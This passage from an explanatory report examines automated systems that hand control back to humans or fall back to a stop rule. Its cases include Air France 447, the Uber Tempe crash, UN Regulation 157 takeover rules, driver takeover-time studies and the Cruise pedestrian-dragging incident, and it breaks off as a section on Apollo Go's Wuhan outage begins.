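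CoDoC shifted cases between the model and radiologists in a similar way, though it was given no information about groups. For women over 70, the diagnostic model had much lower specificity than the radiologist, and CoDoC deferred more of their cases. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the radiologist alone still did better for this group.

In MASAI, AI support improved sensitivity across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without it. Screening with AI support therefore still missed nearly three in ten cancers in these women, compared with about two in ten among all women.

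## Air France 447: an autopilot that hands over suddenly

The autopilot and flight computers on Air France flight 447 followed rules that engineers had written, and the aircraft had no learned components. The case matters for AI systems because the fallback was a sudden handover to the pilots, and investigators examined it in unusual detail. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

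### From autopilot to impact

The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge, with the less experienced one flying and the other monitoring. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in light turbulence, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure to determine airspeed.

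| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. The flying copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. The flight computers switch to a mode without the usual stall protection. |
| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
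| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying copilot sets full thrust and continues to pull up. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds become invalid and the warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying copilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the warning restarts. |
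| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The crew never identified the stall, and the angle of attack stayed above 35° until the crash.

### What the automation did as designed

The A330 takes three separate measurements of its airspeed. Its flight computers normally use the middle value and reject any value that differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers change from "normal law" to a form of "alternate law". On Flight 447, this runtime monitor detected a real fault, and the autopilot disconnected about a second after the first disturbance.

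In normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and relies on a stall warning instead. The pilots therefore lost the autopilot and the protection against stalling at almost the same moment.

The stall warning also worked as designed. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the sensors' readings as invalid and silence the warning to prevent false alarms. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it brought the readings back and restarted the warning, which made it look like a mistake. On at least two occasions the flying copilot seems to have reacted by pulling up, which silenced the warning again.

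### What the crew faced

The aircraft had become harder to fly. It rolled 8.4° in two seconds before anyone touched the controls. In alternate law, the stick moved the roll surfaces directly, which the copilot was not used to at high altitude. Pitch control (nose up or down) still worked much as before. BEA notes that the aircraft would have stayed practically level without pitch input, so the copilot needed to make only moderate corrections in roll. He moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and pulled back hard enough to climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

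The instruments gave conflicting information. The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet, which may have prompted the copilot to pull up. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it returned in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and that warning. The messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the copilot may have thought he was flying too fast. He later reduced the thrust to idle.

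The computers had identified that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The monitoring copilot spent time reading these messages aloud when he could have been watching the climb.

### The findings and the dispute over blame

The BEA lists the pilots' inappropriate inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that caused the crash. It attributes these partly to the missing message, the flight director, the design of the stall warning and the lack of training. Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise produced no warning messages, and neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude.

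The official safety case relied on a crew first stabilising the aircraft, then diagnosing the fault and applying the right procedure. The later steps depended on the first, so once the pilots had lost control of the flight path, they could no longer work out what was wrong.

BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, the relief of the captain and the reporting of earlier incidents. In its analysis, it also questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically, and suggested a stall warning that never switches off might be better in some conditions.

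Airbus and Air France have blamed pilot error. The best evidence for their view is that the aircraft responded correctly to the controls until it left its safe range, all the speed displays recovered within about a minute, and earlier crews with the same fault had not strayed far from their flight path. But those crews had also often failed to apply the procedure, and almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. The BEA concluded that other crews could be expected to ignore the first, brief warning, as this one did.

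A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of manslaughter in May 2026. The appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors focused on poor training and the failure to follow up on earlier incidents. Both companies said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

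For someone designing a fallback, how often ordinary crews would make such errors matters more than who is guilty. The errors are part of r, the fallback's own risk in the decision rule, whoever is to blame.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued long before the crash that this kind of fallback undermines itself. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators supervise automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and the operator gets less practice for them because the automation does the routine work.

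Her argument covers three things that a person needs in a takeover:

- **Manual skill.** Timing and the size of corrections get worse without practice. An operator who was once an expert may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth.
- **Knowledge of the system.** People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result.
- **A sense of the current situation.** Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

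An operator usually takes over because something is wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

Flight 447 fits much of this argument, including the overcorrection in roll. But skill loss through disuse is only part of the explanation, because the copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at that altitude. Bainbridge had also warned that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have.

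### Testing pilots' skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills airline pilots keep. Sixteen active Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice. An experimenter asked the pilots being tested about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

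The sixteen pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. During arrivals, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet without the autopilot and flight director, and 1 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

Navigating without the flight computer was much harder for them. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

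The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed displays | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

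The airspeed test resembles flight 447 and weakens the claim that only an unusually poor crew would get into trouble. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France copilot did not do. The 747's warning shakes the control column, so it may be harder to overlook than a sound.

These results support Bainbridge's claim about mental skills more than her claim about manual ones. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that found the same difference in pilots who had not flown for four months. The 2014 study cannot show how much skill each pilot had lost, because it did not test them earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who flew without automation. It did find that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and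 triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Following the flight closely may preserve these skills, or the more capable pilots may be better at paying attention.

### Safer ways to hand over

The automation could instead hold a safe pitch and thrust while the crew diagnoses the fault. Ice in the Pitot probes does not affect the pitch reading, which comes from inertial sensors. Such blockages generally clear in one or two minutes, so the automation would not have to hold the aircraft for long. But it would need to choose suitable values rather than keep the latest ones. Flight 447 had been slowing down for turbulence when the automatic thrust control disconnected, so the thrust locked at 84% of the engines' reference speed, below the figure of about 95% needed for level flight.

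Pilots can also do this themselves. The procedure for unreliable airspeed already told crews to set a safe pitch and thrust where necessary. Bainbridge recommends such well-rehearsed responses to "buy time", if operators practise them often in a realistic simulator. But BEA found that crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise generally did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre, so automating it could be more reliable.

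A gradual handover would give pilots time to understand the situation before taking full control. The automation could announce the fault, keep the wings level and pass over one task at a time. This works only if the automation can still fly safely during the handover, so after suddenly losing airspeed readings it would first need a way to hold pitch and thrust. Partial automation can also confuse people. When Casner and colleagues had pilots abandon a landing, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. Drivers face a similar problem with much less training, as the section on automated driving explains.

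Regular practice helps with any of these designs, just as a data centre's fixed rules need occasional use to stay reliable. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots sometimes fly without the flight director and practise navigation and diagnosis more often.

The practice also has to include surprises. In their study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments at their airline handled the three faults no better than the other pilots, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures. BEA similarly criticises simulator sessions in which crews know roughly what is coming. Such sessions teach the procedure but give pilots little practice at recognising when they need it.

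## Automated driving: the human driver as fallback

Drivers have much less training than airline pilots, and traffic often gives them only seconds to act. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's main fallback in an emergency was the operator in the driver's seat.

### The crash in Tempe

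The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk. The record below comes from the US accident investigators' final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
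|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Changes between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
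| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the positions it had recorded and predicted a new path from the type of object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the system kept discarding the data that would have shown this.

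The car reported no sensor or system faults during the trip. A consistency check like those in the section on aircraft taxiing might have flagged the shifting classifications, since a real object does not change from a vehicle into a bicycle.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The system gave her no signal that the delay had begun.

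After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If the car couldn't avoid a collision within these limits, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It left any harder braking to the operator, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

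When the system recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), about 22 m from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced its speed at that point to roughly √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s (18 mph). But with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped little.

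The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

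After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changes, and to brake even if braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber said the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Why the operator was a weak fallback

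The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again only one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

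She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds.

Her task made inattention likely. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The crash came 39 minutes into the trip, and Bainbridge cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

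The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. It criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent this. The company rarely reviewed its recordings of operators, and less than five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One routine handover proves little, but it illustrates the difference between responding to an alarm and having to notice the failure first. In the emergency, Uber relied on her as both the runtime monitor and the fallback, although people are poor at monitoring for rare failures.

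### What a Level 3 car must do

A Level 3 system does not require the driver to watch the road, so it has to detect when it needs the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for one such system, automated lane keeping, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Amendments in January 2023, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

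The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls the request to take over a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the handover goes as follows:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. It also stops any film or other entertainment on its own screens, and continues to drive.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or another physical signal.
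3. No earlier than ten seconds after the first signal, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².
4. Once the car has stopped, it does not move again without manual input. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop. The section on Cruise and Apollo Go covers what can go wrong when a car stops without a driver's help.

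If an event is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 300 m in ten seconds and then needs another 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must give the alert more than 400 m ahead.

The system cannot plan this far ahead for unexpected roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, so it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem and continue to drive safely. It may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure of the vehicle or the driving system.

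In an emergency, the car must act without waiting for the driver. If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary, or steer away if appropriate, to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It may delay the handover until the danger has passed. Uber's system instead suppressed braking in an emergency and relied on the operator.

The driver may look away but must remain available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning, followed by a transition demand within 15 seconds.

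Even with these limits, a car could drive for some time with its driver asleep. If the driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to detect this, 15 more to issue a transition demand and another ten to begin stopping. At 30 m/s, it would travel 1,650 m in those 55 seconds.

### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time usually runs from the takeover request until the driver starts to steer, brake or press a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, reports that researchers use timing terms inconsistently, so a "reaction time" in one study may be a "takeover time" in another.

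The largest collection of results comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They analysed 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. Some of the variation comes from differences between the tasks. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown, while in another they took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign.

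Several conditions changed the time considerably when the researchers compared them within the same studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Sound added to or replacing a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

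The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. A driver's age made no consistent difference.

A handheld device delays the takeover because the driver must put it down and reach for the controls. At 30 m/s, the car travels another 40 m in the extra 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its built-in screens, but not on a phone in the driver's hand.

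Drivers take over faster on their second attempt, so many experiments may underestimate how long they take in practice. Participants often take over several times in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car might not do so for months. The reported averages also left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response puts nobody in danger.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 studies and ran an experiment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the review found takeover times from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with a mean of 2.96 seconds. Drivers in these studies had an average of 6.37 seconds before the system reached its limit. They took longer when they had more time, averaging 1.14 seconds with three seconds available and 3.04 seconds with seven.

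In the experiment, 26 drivers in a simulator took over from an automated system at 70 mph, with no urgent reason to do so. Beforehand, they either monitored the system or read a newspaper. Eureka, an engineering magazine, reports that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The newspaper readers were slower on average, and their times varied more.

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
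|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 1.9 s | 57 m |
| Mean in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre | 10 s | 300 m |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 s | 771 m |

If a car gave drivers only the average time needed to take over, many would have too little. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore advises designers to consider the whole range of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (correlation of 0.82), but they caution that their data cannot show how much time is safe. Crashes may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who is asleep.

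Under Regulation 157, the car might already have been stopping when the slowest driver in the experiment looked up. Nothing was urgent, so that driver may have been finishing an article, and stronger warnings would probably have produced a faster response. But even a small share of late responses matters in a large fleet. If 1% of drivers failed to respond within ten seconds, a million transition demands would lead to 10,000 stops.

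### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

A driver can take hold of the wheel before understanding what is happening. A driver who has been reading still has to find out where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and why the system has requested a takeover. Similarly, the copilot of Air France Flight 447 took the controls almost immediately but never recognised the stall.

Fast responses can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a demanding task reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. One earlier review found that fully distracted drivers needed at least seven seconds' notice to take over successfully, while another considered ten seconds adequate. Both figures are several times the average takeover time, partly because the driver also needs time to deal with the hazard.

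*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this later phase stabilisation. It describes one experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to prevent a collision. In other studies, stabilisation was almost impossible in some situations, and the researchers recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver.

Regulation 157 requires the car to check that a driver who takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand is attentive before it hands over control, which is meant to prevent an uninformed takeover. The car can confirm that the driver is looking mainly at the road or at the mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned towards the driving task. This check can catch a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it cannot show whether a driver looking ahead has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. Drivers can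 also bypass the check by deliberately steering, braking or accelerating with their hands on the wheel, although the car may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to an ordinary lane-keeping function, because this could leave the driver unsure who was steering. It may reduce its steering support gradually so the driver can get used to the controls again. This is a limited form of the gradual handover discussed in the section on Air France 447.

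### Autopilot disengagements just before impact

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises continuously. A newer UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, available from EUR-Lex, covers such systems and states that the driver remains responsible.

In 2022 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stopped emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to begin responding, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 82 m, so such a late handover gives them no realistic chance to prevent the crash.

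Recording only whether a system was active at the moment of impact can therefore be misleading. This would attribute these crashes to manual driving, although Autopilot had controlled the car for almost the whole approach. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules avoid this by including systems that were active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

But the late disengagements do not show that switching off caused the crashes, because the cars were already close to the stopped vehicles and Autopilot might have hit them even if it had stayed on. Nor do they show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame, because a system may switch off late when it detects the danger late or can no longer control the car. The drivers were supposed to be watching throughout, so they did not have to wait for Autopilot to disengage before braking.

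Cars from other makers than Tesla also give late warnings. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their driver assistance could not handle. As the cars drifted out of their lanes, they issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before crossing the line. Drivers who waited for the request would almost certainly have reacted too late.

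### Why some makers skip Level 3

Few Level 3 cars have reached customers. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW introduced a similar system in 2024. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build.

The requirements of Regulation 157 help explain the cost. The car must handle emergencies, keep driving for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, and bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. This is much of what a Level 4 car must do on the same roads, but a Level 3 car must also monitor the driver and manage the handover. The customer still cannot sleep or move to the back seat, and can use the system only on certain roads and in suitable conditions.

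A Level 2 system is cheaper to offer because the driver remains responsible, and it can operate on more kinds of road. However, it depends on the kind of continuous supervision that failed in Tempe. Better driver monitoring can detect that someone has looked away, but it does not make watching less monotonous.

Other developers have removed the driver from the fallback. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, tested a motorway system with its own employees in 2013. It abandoned the approach after finding that they stopped paying attention and that one had fallen asleep. Waymo's driverless cars have to come to a safe stop by themselves, although they can request advice from remote staff.

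## Cruise and Apollo Go: when pulling over or stopping causes harm

A car with no driver cannot ask anyone on board to take over, so its fallback has to be a rule, usually to pull over or to stop in the lane. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car dragged an injured woman along the road as it pulled over. In Wuhan in 2026, driverless taxis stopped in place and left passengers stranded among fast traffic.

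### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed a junction on a green light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and its driver fled.

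The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its analysis appears in a public filing by Cruise (2024), along with an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise had hired both firms.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph. The Cruise car is doing about 18 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet from the point of impact. |
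| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side collision. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop. |
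| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

It is debatable whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) concludes that the car had enough time, but meeting that deadline would have left no time to recognise her. A human driver would typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react. Braking slightly later could still have made the impact less severe.

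The dragging is easier to judge because the car had already stopped. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over to get out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense if another vehicle has scraped the car's side.

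An error about the woman's position determined the software's choice. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference, because it treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person.

The software located an impact using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. It had begun to track the woman only intermittently within a second of the Nissan hitting her. As the Cruise car reached her, its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but for a less severe side collision it selected a stop in the outermost lane.

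The car was already in the outermost lane, but it did not classify this as a valid stopping place because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. With a correct map, it would have met the position requirement without moving, despite misclassifying the collision.

The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty tracking that had contributed to the emergency. The Nissan caused the woman to fall in front of the car, but the car failed to track her reliably as she fell, and it then used that tracking data to decide what to do after hitting her. A collision with something a car has not tracked properly is a reason to distrust the tracking.

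A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so they did not affect the manoeuvre.

The car stopped because its wheel sensors showed that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software responded as if the car had a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. The check compared the wheels with one another and did not use the cameras or lidar, so it still worked when they had failed to locate her. But it did not trigger until four seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

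Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing before the wheels began to slip.

### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, covers the collision detection software in 950 driving systems (NHTSA recall 23E-086). A defect in the software could cause a car to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash.

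Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that rate would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The company's representatives did not mention it in most of those briefings. They relied on a video, which some of the officials probably could not see properly because of poor internet connections.

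### Koopman's safety lessons

Koopman argues that the car should have recognised danger before the woman fell into its lane. While she was crossing in front of it, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other necessary precautions. The car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possible effects of a collision between them. Koopman recommends treating an accident in the next lane as a hazard, since nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up.

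Koopman's main rule for the fallback is that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. He also expects maps to contain errors, so a car needs a way to avoid harm when its map is wrong.

If the car had waited briefly, a person could have judged whether it should move. Instead, it started pulling over about a twentieth of a second after its first stop. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already pulling over. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Koopman found no indication that Cruise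 had called the responders. He recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services immediately whenever they suspect an injury.

He also argues that Cruise removed human supervisors from its cars too early. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that a supervisor would have prevented the first impact, but a supervisor would need much less vigilance to notice that the car had just run over someone.

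Koopman suggests that public criticism may have influenced the design. Cruise cars had blocked traffic and interfered with emergency responders, and a company under pressure to keep roads clear has a reason to make its cars move quickly after a collision.

### When staying put is the wrong rule

The recall might suggest a simpler rule, which is never to move after something goes wrong. Whether this is safer depends on the risks of moving and waiting. Let q be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, m the probability that the car hits someone else while moving, and s the probability that another vehicle hits it if it stays. If all these collisions would be equally bad, moving is safer only when

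**q + m < s**

Suppose a car has just hit something small and unidentified on a quiet street. If q is one in ten and s is one in 10,000, the car should clearly stay. Now suppose a car loses its network connection on a fast road without having hit anything. If q is close to zero, m is one in 10,000 and s is one in 100, it should move. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why one rule cannot suit both cases.

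The speed of the traffic has a large effect on s. Exponent gives two to three seconds as a typical response time for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night. If the driver behind responds in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², the distance needed to stop is:

| Speed of following car | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 28 m | 12.5 m | about 40 m |
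| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 56 m | 49 m | about 105 m |

A car that stops just after a bend may be visible from 40 m away but not from 105 m, so the same stop could be reasonably safe on a city street and very dangerous on an urban expressway.

The inequality also leaves out harm to people far from the car. If a stationary car blocks a fire engine, the delay may injure someone several streets away. A car needs a reason to stay that outweighs this harm. The Cruise car would have had one, because a woman was underneath it.

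Waiting also becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. A car that stays still for 30 seconds while a person checks its cameras is exposed to much less traffic than one that waits two hours for a recovery crew, so a short wait followed by a decision would often be better than a permanent stop. But this only works if the car can reach somebody who has time to answer.

### The Apollo Go outage in Wuhan

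Apollo Go is the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped on roads across Wuhan at about the same time.

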